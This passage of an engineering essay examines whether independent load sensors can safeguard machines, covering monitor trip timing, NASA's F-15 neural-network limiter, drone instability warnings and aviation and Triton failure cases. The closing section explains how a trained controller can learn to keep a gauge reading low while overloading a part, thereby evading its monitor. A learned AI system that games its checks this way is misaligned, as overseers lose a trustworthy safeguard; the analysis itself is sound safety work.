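The monitor can also send a test input to the machine itself, like the trial step in Xia's experiment. It might move an aileron by a degree and check that the measured load changes by the expected amount, which would reveal a gauge stuck at a safe-looking value. This test needs a model of the load and some access to the actuator, which makes the gauge less independent. The input also has to be large enough to distinguish a real discrepancy from noise. In Xia's experiment, most of the unsafe requests that got past the gate because of wrong phase labels had passed a trial at only a quarter of the requested size, where the typical discrepancy was less than twice the noise. A larger trial would have revealed more, but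 on an aircraft it would also put more load on the part the gauge is meant to protect.

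## Whether a measured load arrives in time to stop a bad command

A gauge on an actuator arm measures the effect of a command, so a bad command always has some effect before the monitor can react, whereas a check on the command itself can act before anything moves. The load keeps rising while the monitor detects the problem and the fallback corrects it. If the arm breaks during that time, the gauge is of little use, even if it is fully independent of the controller.

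### How far below the limit the monitor must trip

The safe set contains every state in which the machine is within its limits. A state includes speeds and positions as well as loads, because they determine what happens next. In some safe states, it is already too late to keep the machine within its limits. For example, the load on an arm may be at 95 per cent of its limit and rising too fast to be stopped before it passes the limit. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. The monitor has to trip early enough that the machine is still in the recoverable set when the fallback takes over.

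A simple monitor compares one load with one trip level. Suppose that a bad command makes the load rise at 200 per cent of its limit per second (all the numbers in this example are invented). Filtering and converting the signal takes 0.02 seconds, the monitor waits another 0.03 seconds to rule out a glitch, and the actuator needs 0.10 seconds to stop the surface and start bringing it back. The load therefore rises for 0.15 seconds after it crosses the trip level, which adds 30 percentage points. To keep the peak within the limit, the engineer needs

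trip level ≤ 100% − (200% per second × 0.15 s) = 70%

If normal manoeuvres reach 75 per cent, a monitor set at 70 per cent will trip on them. Setting it at 80 per cent would avoid these false trips, but a runaway load would then peak at 110 per cent. No trip level prevents both false trips and overload. The designer could cut the delay to less than 0.125 seconds, slow the actuator so that the load rises by less than about 167 per cent per second, or make the arm a little over 5 per cent stronger. Any one of these changes would allow a workable trip level, but with almost no margin.

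Another option is to use the speed at which the load is rising. The monitor could trip when

y + 0.15 × (rate of change of y) ≥ 100%

where y is the load as a percentage of its limit. The runaway load still trips the monitor at 70 per cent. A normal manoeuvre that passes 75 per cent while rising at 50 per cent per second scores only 82.5, so the monitor leaves it alone. But this test is very sensitive to vibration. A vibration of only 1 per cent of the limit, at 20 cycles per second, changes at up to 126 per cent per second and can add 19 points to the score. A filter would remove most of it, but would also add to the delay.

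### Runaway commands on NASA's F-15

NASA faced this problem when it put neural networks on its modified F-15 to help pilots land damaged aircraft. In the project slides *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, Bosworth describes this aim as reducing the skill and luck needed to survive. In the first generation, software estimated how the aircraft's behaviour had changed and recalculated the control law. In the second, three networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, adjusted the commands directly, without this estimate, whenever the aircraft did not respond as it should.

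The team deliberately created failures for the networks to correct. They froze the left half of the horizontal tail, or made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) responded to angle of attack. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the largest canard change left the aircraft barely stable without the networks. With smaller changes, the networks improved its stability margins but kept adjusting themselves for as long as the pilot manoeuvred.

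The frozen tail gave the mixed results described earlier. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes trace the roll oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. The roll network could have compensated, but the engineers had set it to ignore small errors to keep it from learning too much from them, and the errors during the oscillation were small enough to be ignored.

Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that running the networks on a single processor, outside the flight computers that held the safety monitors, made the system simpler but added risk, because there was no second processor to compare it with. Their main worry was a hardover. The pilots also wanted disengaging a network to change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g, and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, from steady flight.

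The first monitor compared acceleration, angle of attack, rotation rates and other flight measurements with fixed limits. In a test of a nose-up hardover, it disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues call both responses unacceptable. They don't say so, but both tests were almost certainly run in the simulator, since nobody would deliberately take a piloted research aircraft to 10.5 g.

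The vertical acceleration rose by 4.5 g after the trip. With the same overshoot, the monitor would have had to trip at about 1.5 g to keep the peak at 6 g. An earlier trip would probably have reduced the overshoot, since the aircraft would have been pitching more slowly. But the flight tests included turns at 3 and 4 g, so a monitor with a much lower setting would have tripped during planned manoeuvres. This is the same conflict as in the invented example.

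### A moving limit on the network's commands

NASA's solution was to limit the commands. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe the design work at West Virginia University on what the team called a floating limiter. It puts a window around each of the network's commands and lets the window move, but only slowly. The upper edge of the window at time step n is

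U(n) = min{ s(n) + Δ, U(n−1) + R × δt }

where s is the command, Δ is how far above the command the edge may sit, R is the fastest rate at which the edge can rise, and δt is the length of a time step. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction.

Small, quick corrections pass through unchanged because they stay inside the window. The window moves with large but slow changes, such as rebalancing the aircraft after a failure. If a command moves far and fast in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window and the limiter holds it there. At the same time, the network stops learning and a persistence counter starts. If the command turns back in time, the counter resets. Otherwise, the flight computers disengage the network. A fixed outer limit handles commands that gradually move too far without reaching the edge of the window.

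For pitch, Larson and colleagues list a Δ of 52 degrees per second squared (the networks' commands were angular accelerations) and a counter limit of 0.1 seconds. In the settings for an undamaged aircraft, the edge of the window could rise by at most 90 degrees per second squared each second, or 9 in 0.1 seconds. A runaway pitch command that started in the middle of the window would therefore reach about 61 before the network was disengaged, compared with an outer limit of 300. The limiter also takes time to disengage the network, but this delay does much less harm because the aircraft never receives the full bad command during it.

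This limiter held the acceleration in the hardover tests to about 2.3 g. In one of the results that Larson and colleagues label as simulated, the aircraft had a canard fault and the network then commanded a hardover. Without the limiter, the vertical acceleration peaked at 11 g and loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design limit load. With it, the acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g and those loads were well below 80 per cent of the limit.

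That 80 per cent was the engineers' target. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the load at any station they modelled exceeded 80 per cent of its design limit, they normally did not fly that test. They made an exception only if further analysis showed that the simulator's preset stick movements had contributed to the high load and a rerun with a real pilot's recorded inputs stayed within the target. The remaining 20 per cent was a margin for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the network.

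In a few simulated cases, mostly with the largest failures, the limiter wrongly disengaged the network almost immediately or in the middle of a manoeuvre. Replacing the preset inputs with recorded pilot inputs also solved this problem, because human pilots compensated for the failure and preset inputs could not. The engineers also gave the window different settings for normal flight, the first seconds after a failure and the period after that, since a failure legitimately requires large commands. Napolitano and colleagues point out that tuning the limiter to detect problems sooner also produces more false alarms.

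*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that in flight the limiter caused no needless trips with normal piloting and a few with aggressive flying. According to Bosworth's slides, the only safety disengagements came from very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights are therefore good evidence about false trips, but they never tested the limiter against a network that was actually producing runaway commands.

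A command limiter also misses some faults that a gauge can detect. If a valve sticks open, the commands may look normal while the surface moves to its stop. A network that learns something slightly wrong, like the one behind the roll oscillation, can make the aircraft harder to fly without sending a command large or fast enough to trigger the limiter.

### Would strain gauges have been quicker?

The monitor that failed measured acceleration and the aircraft's flight state, not strain, so its failure shows only that waiting for the whole aircraft to respond was too slow. When a tail surface deflects, the air loads its actuator arm almost at once, before the much heavier aircraft has time to pitch up. A strain gauge on that arm should have given an earlier warning than the accelerometer. A gauge in the forward fuselage would probably have given less extra warning time, because much of the load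 there comes from the acceleration.

It is unknown whether the lead would have been long enough. NASA's later load-feedback flights on the F/A-18 show that strain readings can be fast enough for a control law, but the feedback was meant to keep loads down in ordinary manoeuvres, not to stop a runaway command.

The F-15 carried strain instrumentation, which NASA had calibrated in its loads laboratory. According to Bomben and colleagues, the team also wanted an on-board load monitor, but planned to base it on a model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places from the aircraft's motion and control inputs. The model needed more memory than the flight control processor had, so the team ran it in the control room and used it to plan the flights. They later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough for an on-board monitor. They had to adjust the model's limits after comparing its predictions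 with the measured loads, and on board each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight software.

For the 2006 flights, the team chose only manoeuvres in which the model's worst predicted load was no more than 70 per cent of the design limit. Most measured loads stayed below 70 per cent, but some on the ailerons reached 84 per cent. This supports measuring loads as well as predicting them, even if the measurement is too slow to stop a hardover.

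High loads on the ailerons mattered less than those on the tail. The aileron's structure was stronger than its actuator, so when the aerodynamic load was too high, the actuator gave way and the deflection decreased. The tail's actuators were strong enough to damage the structure. Where the design allows a weaker actuator, it limits the load with no detection delay, but it may not move the surface far enough when the pilot needs it to.

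### Loads that leave enough time

The delay matters much less when a load builds slowly. If the load rises at 2 per cent of its limit per second, it gains only 0.3 percentage points during a delay of 0.15 seconds, so the monitor could trip at 99 per cent if the gauge were accurate enough. Ice collecting on a wing or heat expanding a clamped pipe might load a part this slowly. The trip level then depends far more on the gauge's accuracy than on its speed.

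Fatigue damage builds up even more slowly. Thousands of moderate loads can crack a part that would easily survive any one of them. A learned controller might cause this by making small, jerky corrections all day, all well within its limits. A monitor that counts load cycles can report the problem minutes or hours late and still be useful, because the remedy is to inspect the part or retrain the controller. NASA's limiter could not have caught this problem, because it was designed to let small, fast commands through.

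Contact forces lie somewhere in between. When a robot arm presses against something, the force rises at roughly the stiffness of the contact multiplied by the arm's speed. An arm moving at 100 millimetres per second into padding that pushes back with 10 newtons per millimetre sees the force rise by 1,000 newtons per second. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, the monitor lets through an extra 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the same arm hits a steel fixture a hundred times stiffer, the extra force could be 2,000 newtons. (These figures are also invented, and they ignore any bending of the arm.)

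A stiff joint helps the monitor because it passes the contact force to the torque sensor almost immediately and stores little energy. A springy joint delays the signal and keeps pushing for a moment after the monitor cuts the power, but it also makes the force rise more gradually. The designer has to measure both effects before deciding which joint is safer.

### Early warning of instability in drones

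Ideally, a monitor would recognise trouble before any load or motion became abnormal. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, working with ecologists, have tried this on small four-rotor drones. They avoided calculating a safe set because the calculation needs a model of the machine, and damage makes that model wrong.

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, use an effect called critical slowing down. A stable machine recovers quickly from a small disturbance, but recovery takes longer as it approaches instability. If x is the deviation from normal, a simple model is

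x(k+1) = a × x(k) + noise

When *a* is 0.5, half of each disturbance remains at the next measurement. As *a* approaches 1, disturbances hardly fade. The researchers estimated *a* by removing slow trends from the readings and calculating how closely each reading correlates with the one before it. They used the rotor speeds that the drone's ordinary motor electronics already measure, over a moving window of 0.6 seconds.

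In 247 test flights, the drone flew either undamaged or with 10 or 15 per cent cut off one propeller blade at a time. It consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage and sometimes did so at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. At 10 per cent it still followed its path closely, but the correlation had already begun to rise. A reading from a damaged flight was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59 per cent of the time at 10 per cent damage and 76 per cent of the time at 15 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

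The effect is real, but these figures are far from reliable enough to trigger an alarm during a single flight. They include the three undamaged rotors, which dilutes the signal. Wind can also raise the correlation, so moderate damage is hard to distinguish from gusts. The method needs baseline readings from a healthy machine and doesn't show how close the machine is to instability. The researchers calculated the correlation after the flights, not in real time.

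A second paper, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), attempts the harder task of predicting when control will be lost. Its method runs several detectors, each using a different length of past data. The detector with the shortest window reacts first, and the order and spacing of the alarms give an estimate of the time left. In most of the tests, very fast spinning drove the drones into growing oscillations, and the researchers counted control as lost when a drone tipped more than 90 degrees.

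On the smallest drone, the method detected 48 of 49 losses of control, on average about 0.44 seconds ahead. The longest warning in the study was 0.9 seconds. On a larger drone, it detected all 34 losses of control. It also detected all eight cases in which two other drones suddenly shot upwards out of control, although the researchers had set up most of the method on a different drone. But it raised false alarms on three of the 17 normal flights of the first two drones, which would be a serious nuisance if each alarm forced a landing.

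A 0.44-second warning is nearly three times as long as the delay in the invented example, so it could be very useful if a fallback were ready to act on it, but neither study connected the warning to one. The method also works only when the machine approaches instability gradually. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues exclude impacts and sudden catastrophic faults, and a hardover from a healthy, stable state would probably give no more warning than those.

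The Delft method is independent of the controller in that it requires no knowledge of how the controller works, but its hardware is less independent because its readings come from the same electronics that drive the motors. A strain gauge on each rotor arm might provide a more independent signal, but neither study tried one.

### How to test a particular machine

An engineer could find out whether the gauge is fast enough for one machine by adapting NASA's simulated hardovers. The engineer first runs the machine through all its normal work, including the most aggressive movements, and records the highest load. The engineer then sets the monitor just above that load and commands the worst possible hardover at many points in each movement, in both directions and at the speeds where the load rises fastest. If the highest peak stays below the part's limit, with some margin for error, the gauge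 is fast enough. In the invented example it isn't, because a monitor set at 76 per cent would let the load reach 106 per cent.

The test needs the real gauge, filter, electronics and actuator, since their delays determine whether the measurement arrives in time. A simulator can stand in for the rest of the machine, and a strong test rig for any part that might break. The fallback also has to take over in each run, because the load may keep rising after the bad command is cut off. On the F-15, momentum added 4.5 g after the network was disengaged.

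If the gauge fails the test, the engineer can repeat it with a command limiter in place. Suppose the limiter halves the rate at which the load can rise, from 200 to 100 per cent of the limit per second. The load then rises only 15 points during the same 0.15-second delay, so the monitor can trip at 85 per cent, comfortably above the 75 per cent that normal manoeuvres reach. The gauge would be fast enough for bad commands that pass through the limiter, but not necessarily for a stuck valve, which can move the surface at full speed despite the limiter.

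## What accidents and attacks show about shared software and shared sensors

A gauge that is fast enough can still fail at the same time as the part it checks. The beta factor and the software experiments suggest that such joint failures are more common than multiplying the separate failure probabilities would predict, and accident investigations show how they happen. In the cases below, designers had duplicated or tripled the equipment, but it still failed because of something the copies had in common or because the software relied on one bad reading. None of the machines had a separate load sensor that could overrule the controls, so we can only infer whether one would have helped.

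### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. It had two inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a rocket's attitude and velocity. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so the main computer could switch over at once. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

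The fault was in a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Engineers kept the routine on Ariane 5 because they didn't want to change software that had worked on Ariane 4. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after ignition the value became too large to convert.

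The specification required a unit to report a failure and stop its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not happened. About two seconds later, the rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the load tore the boosters away from the core.

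For this fault, the beta factor was effectively 100 per cent. The Board blames a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Stopping a unit and switching to the other makes sense if a chip breaks in one of them, but when the program they share is wrong, the same rule shuts down both units even though their hardware works. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They thought the other three were physically limited or had plenty of margin.

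The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference units, and the full flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. The inquiry board says that a ground test of the units with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

A load sensor in the nozzle actuators would not have run this code, and it might have detected the abnormal load before the rocket broke up. But a monitor using it would have had no good fallback. The Board says the rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate once the processor has stopped, so centring the nozzles might only have delayed the break-up. Having the inertial units keep sending their best estimates, as the Board recommends, would have been more useful.

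The rocket did have one physical check that worked. Its self-destruct system was triggered when the links between the boosters and the core broke, about four kilometres up and one kilometre from the launch pad. The links acted as a very crude structural sensor, which worked despite the bad guidance data. It could not save the rocket, but the debris fell on swamp and savanna.

### Two frozen sensors on XL Airways Germany 888T

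Airliners in the Airbus A320 family have three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. The flight control computers use them to keep the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. If one sensor fails, the computers should be able to reject its reading because the other two agree. On two flights, in 2008 and 2014, two of the three sensors froze at nearly the same angle.

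The first accident involved an A320 that XL Airways Germany was about to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe their investigation with colleagues at the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Three days before the flight, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the freshly painted aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. Albright, in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, quotes the BEA's finding that the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning because the two sensors stopped at about the same time and at almost the same angle, roughly 4 degrees.

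The crew were flying to check the aircraft's systems, including the stall protection. Airbus's manual called for this check at 14,000 feet, but they improvised it at about 4,000. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to act, but it couldn't because the two frozen sensors were stuck at the angle measured in cruise. At 99 knots the stall warning sounded, and the captain added thrust and pushed the nose down. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail fully nose-up. The trim stopped working soon afterwards, when the computers changed to a more basic control mode, and nobody trimmed by hand. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people aboard.

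The stall warning came from the third sensor, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. So a good sensor with a separate route to the cockpit did raise the alarm, but the recovery failed. David and Sartorius don't say whether the flight control computers had already rejected that sensor. The computers did reject all three air data units after the stall, but the Foundation attributes this to airspeed readings that diverged as the aircraft rolled and pitched.

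Earlier, two of the aircraft's computers had also produced conflicting estimates of its weight. One used the angle of attack, while the other subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. A cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The comparison was in effect a residual test, and it had detected the frozen sensors.

### How Lufthansa 1829's computers treated the working sensor

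On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people aboard. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), report that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb, at an outside temperature of −35°C, and gave a constant reading of about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection acts at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, even though the co-pilot was pulling his stick three-quarters of the way back. The commander took over, pulled all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

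The threshold falls as speed increases, so the protection can keep lowering the nose as the aircraft accelerates in a dive. In the worst case, even pulling the stick all the way back cannot stop this, according to a safety directive quoted in Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), an article by a former Boeing avionics engineer.

According to the BFU's account of the computers' logic, which comes from Airbus, the computers compared each of the three readings with their mean and rejected any that was too far from it. As long as the first two passed, the computers used only those two to calculate the angle of attack. The third sensor, which was the good one, therefore had no influence on the protection even before the computers rejected it. They did so about a minute after the autopilot disengaged, when the aircraft was already diving. Satcom Guru describes both Airbus events as two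 bad sensors outvoting one good one, but on the Lufthansa flight the outvoting came too late to have caused the dive.

Comparing readings with the mean also guarantees that the system rejects the correct sensor first when the other two are stuck at the same value. If two sensors are stuck at s and the third correctly reads a, the mean is (2s + a)/3. The correct reading differs from the mean by two-thirds of the gap between a and s, and each stuck reading by only one-third, so the correct sensor always reaches the rejection threshold first. Using the median wouldn't have helped, because three sensors can tolerate only one bad reading.

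The crew and the technicians on the ground were at first misled in the same way. A fault message named sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off its air data unit. The crew tried this, but it made no difference, so they switched the unit back on. The technicians then looked at the three readings and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers dropped the stall protection and the aircraft flew normally. This was 55 minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and for much of that time the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

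The cause of the freezing is less clear than on the XL flight. The BFU watched the manufacturer examine all three sensors and reports no contamination, damage or defect that would explain it. All three were the same model, which regulators later found to be more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer design. *AD 2015-0135R3*, a directive from the European aviation regulator EASA, deals with replacing the sensors.

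### What a load measurement could have added

A limit on wing load would not have helped on either flight. In level flight, the wings carry the aircraft's weight at any speed, so the load on the XL aircraft would have looked normal as it slowed towards the stall. On the Lufthansa flight, pushing the nose down reduced the load.

But a load measurement could have shown that the angle readings were wrong. The lift on a wing is approximately

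L = q × S × C(α)

where q is the dynamic pressure, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient, which increases with the angle of attack α until the wing stalls. The XL aircraft slowed from 136 to 99 knots in nearly level flight, with its flaps already set for landing. Dynamic pressure therefore dropped by about 47 per cent. The wings could support the same weight only by meeting the air at a much steeper angle, so readings that stayed constant must have been wrong.

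L could come from strain gauges in the wings, or from the aircraft's weight and the accelerometers that airliners already carry. Airbus seems to have chosen the second method. A safety directive published by the US Department of Transportation requires new flight control software for the A320 family that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. According to an unofficial source, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret's pilots' forum thread *A320 AOA* (2023), the software checks whether each sensor's angle is consistent with the load factor.

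This kind of check can't detect a frozen sensor in steady cruise, because the frozen reading is still correct. It also needs the airspeed and weight, so it is less independent than a simple load limit. On the Lufthansa flight, it could still have been very valuable, because the aircraft already had a safe fallback that a monitor might have switched to within seconds.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down twice within three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The aircraft had three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. Two worked normally, but the third sent brief spikes of false data.

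The flight control computers read each angle about 20 times a second and compared it with the median of the three. If a unit's reading stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they marked the unit as faulty. The spikes were too short to trigger this check. To filter out short spikes, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. They then accepted the current reading, even if it came from another spike.

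One such spike indicated an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, and the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down to prevent a stall. This time, bad sensors were not in the majority. The computers had two correct readings, but their filter had not been designed for spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so adding another computer with the same filter would not have helped.

Australian investigators knew of no other case of this combination in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. An ordinary test programme would almost certainly have missed it.

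A structural load limit would have missed it too. Vertical acceleration reached about −0.8 g, enough for people without seat belts to hit the ceiling, but large airliners must withstand at least −1 g at cruising speeds. But comparing the load with the angle of attack would have exposed the spike at once, because a wing at 50 degrees is deeply stalled and could not have held the aircraft in smooth, level flight.

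### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but Boeing's MCAS software used only one of them on any given flight. When that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading was still high, MCAS pushed it down again. On Lion Air 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, and 346 people died on the two flights.

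The sensors had failed in different ways. The Lion Air sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's readings went wrong just after take-off. According to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*, the BEA concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it.

One faulty angle-of-attack vane affected much more than MCAS. Satcom Guru explains that the same vane feeds the stall warning and the corrections to airspeed and altitude, and that a false angle can put the displayed speed off by tens of knots and the altitude by hundreds of feet. A stall warning based on angle of attack is supposed to protect a crew that can't trust the airspeed, but here the faulty vane made both wrong. The BEA's comments on the Ethiopian accident report note that the false reading set off the left stick shaker, which vibrates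 the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots have to respond to the shaker with a memorized stall procedure, so the false reading gave the software bad data and also signaled the crew to use the wrong procedure.

False alarms can also make people distrust real ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes an A320 crew who mistook a brief disagreement between airspeed readings for an angle-of-attack problem. The procedure for that problem included a caution about false stall warnings, so the crew ignored a genuine one.

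Boeing proposed that MCAS use both sensors and be disabled when they disagree. This is a good remedy for one bad sensor, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Satcom Guru recommends first checking each sensor by itself. A large constant error should be visible during the take-off roll, and a vane that jumps faster than the aircraft could pitch has failed. These tests could have caught both failures, though they would probably miss a vane that slowly freezes at a plausible angle. Satcom Guru also warns that adding a third sensor without better fault detection might make the system more complex and less available.

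A load gauge on the mechanism that moves the tail would probably have tripped too late. MCAS used the normal trim system, so its first movements would have produced fairly ordinary loads. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew switched off the electric trim, but the air loads were by then too high for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. A load monitor that cut power to the trim motor at that point would have left them with the same problem.

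Wing load would have been more useful as a check on the angle. The Ethiopian aircraft's left sensor read 74.5 degrees, an impossible angle for a plane climbing away from the runway. But the right sensor read about 15 degrees, so comparing the two would have revealed the failure without new hardware.

### The Triton malware

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers read pressures, temperatures and other measurements and shut the process down if a limit is exceeded, even if the ordinary control system has failed. Each had three processors that ran the same program and voted, which protects well against a broken chip.

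The controllers were separate machines, but a network connected them to the computer that engineers used to program them. The attackers reached that computer from the company's other networks. A physical key switch on each controller could block changes to its program, but the plant had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. Voting among the three processors offers little protection against someone with this access, because all three can receive the same altered program.

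The safety system shut down part of the plant in June 2017. Staff apparently treated this as an equipment fault and restarted. In August the system shut down more of the plant, and investigators found the malware. The processors had compared their programs, found a mismatch and gone into a safe state, probably because the attackers had made a mistake. The redundancy therefore helped, and the plant escaped physical damage. More careful attackers might have left the controllers running but unable to protect anything.

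Adding a pressure sensor to those controllers would not have solved the problem, because it would have sent correct readings to a program that could no longer be trusted. Trusted-sensor theory doesn't address this case, since it deals with false measurements and assumes the monitor's own program can be trusted. A spring-loaded relief valve or a pressure switch wired directly to a relay would have kept working, because nobody can reprogram either one over a network.

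### The cases compared

| Case | Redundancy | What was shared | Would a load limit have helped? | Would checking other data against load have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Two inertial units | Software and specification | Probably not; there was no fallback | It might have exposed the false data but could not replace it |
| XL 888T | Three angle sensors | Rinse water that froze | No | Yes |
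| Lufthansa 1829 | Three angle sensors | Sensor model and freezing conditions | No | Yes, once the speed changed |
| Qantas 72 | Three air data units | The filter that all the readings passed through | No | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Two angle sensors, but MCAS used one | One sensor feeding several functions | Probably too late | Yes, but so would the second sensor |
| Triton | Separate controllers with three processors each | Network access and program | Only with its own hardwired trip | Only outside the controllers |

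The fourth column gives little support for using a gauge only as a cut-off. In the four airliner cases, the load was normal or low when the trouble began, so a load measurement would have been useful mainly as evidence that another sensor was wrong. Using it that way requires a residual test. A simple load limit is more independent than a residual test, but it would have helped the least in these accidents. It might work better against a learned controller that overloads a part directly.

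None of these machines had a learned controller. Engineers wrote every control law, and in most cases the software did what its designers had specified. Sensors on a machine controlled by a neural network could freeze or send spikes in the same way, but the network's response would be harder to predict. It might ignore a spike if training had included similar ones, or react badly to a frozen value that training had not included.

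### Counting the checks that work

Accident files are also a poor guide to how often redundancy succeeds, because a successful check usually leaves nothing to investigate. Some successes became known only because a related failure followed. The Lion Air aircraft had the same MCAS problem on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. At the petrochemical plant, the June shutdown looked like routine trouble until August. The Therac-20's blown fuses seemed only a nuisance before the deaths on the Therac-25.

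To find out how often separate checks work, investigators would need to know the total operating hours, how often a check was needed, how often it acted in time, how often it missed and how often it intervened for no reason. Maintenance records contain some of this, but they usually record only what a monitor did, so they omit the dangerous events it missed.

Recorded flight data can fill part of the gap. During the Lufthansa investigation, the BFU received analyses of how often individual angle-of-attack sensors had got stuck on past flights. The analyses used different methods, and the BFU did not know all the details, but an analysis using one consistent method would be very informative. Suppose a given sensor freezes on one flight in 10,000 (an invented figure). If the sensors failed independently, two particular sensors would freeze on the same flight once in 100 million flights. If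 the records showed this happening once in a million flights, shared causes would account for nearly all the double failures.

Airlines could also count the flights on which the new A320 software rejected two frozen sensors and the aircraft landed normally, then search the raw data for cases the software missed. For load monitors, engineers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the monitor's intervention, for example by restarting a simulation from the recorded conditions with the monitor switched off.

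Even with good records, it would take a long time to show that a check is highly reliable. If a check works on all of n independent demands, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one demand in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 demands without a miss. Dangerous commands should be rare on any one machine, so operators would have to pool data from whole fleets and report successes as carefully as accidents.

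## Whether a learned controller can come to defeat the sensor that checks it

A gauge's record of 3,000 demands without a miss applies only to the controllers that produced it. If engineers train the next controller to keep the gauge's reading low, that record may no longer mean much, because the controller can learn movements that keep the reading low while the part carries a dangerous load. It can do this without access to the gauge or its software, by loading the part in a way the gauge doesn't register.

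### Two loads with the same reading

If a metal beam is bolted to a wall at one end, a strain gauge next to the wall can measure bending there. When a robot pushes down on the beam with 100 newtons at a point 2 metres from the wall, the bending moment at the wall is the force times the distance, or 200 newton-metres. If the robot pushes with 400 newtons at 0.5 metres, the moment and the gauge reading are the same. But the shear at the wall, the force that tends to slide the beam down the wall, rises from 100 newtons to 400. A mounting that is weak in shear could fail with no change in the reading.

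If the robot pushes in both places at once, with F₁ at 2 metres and F₂ at 0.5 metres, the moment M and the shear V are

M = 2F₁ + 0.5F₂

V = F₁ + F₂

Taking 1 newton off the far point and adding 4 at the near one leaves M the same and raises V by 3. Suppose training rewards the robot for total force, perhaps because it is pressing a part into place, and penalises any moment above 200. Shifting force to the near point in this way increases the reward without increasing the penalty, so training will tend to end up at 400 newtons, even though defeating the gauge is not one of its objectives.

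A second bending gauge 0.25 metres from the root makes it possible to tell the two pushes apart. The moments there are 175 newton-metres for the far push and 100 for the near one. The shear is the drop in moment between the gauges divided by the distance between them, which is 25/0.25 = 100 newtons for the far push and 100/0.25 = 400 for the near one.

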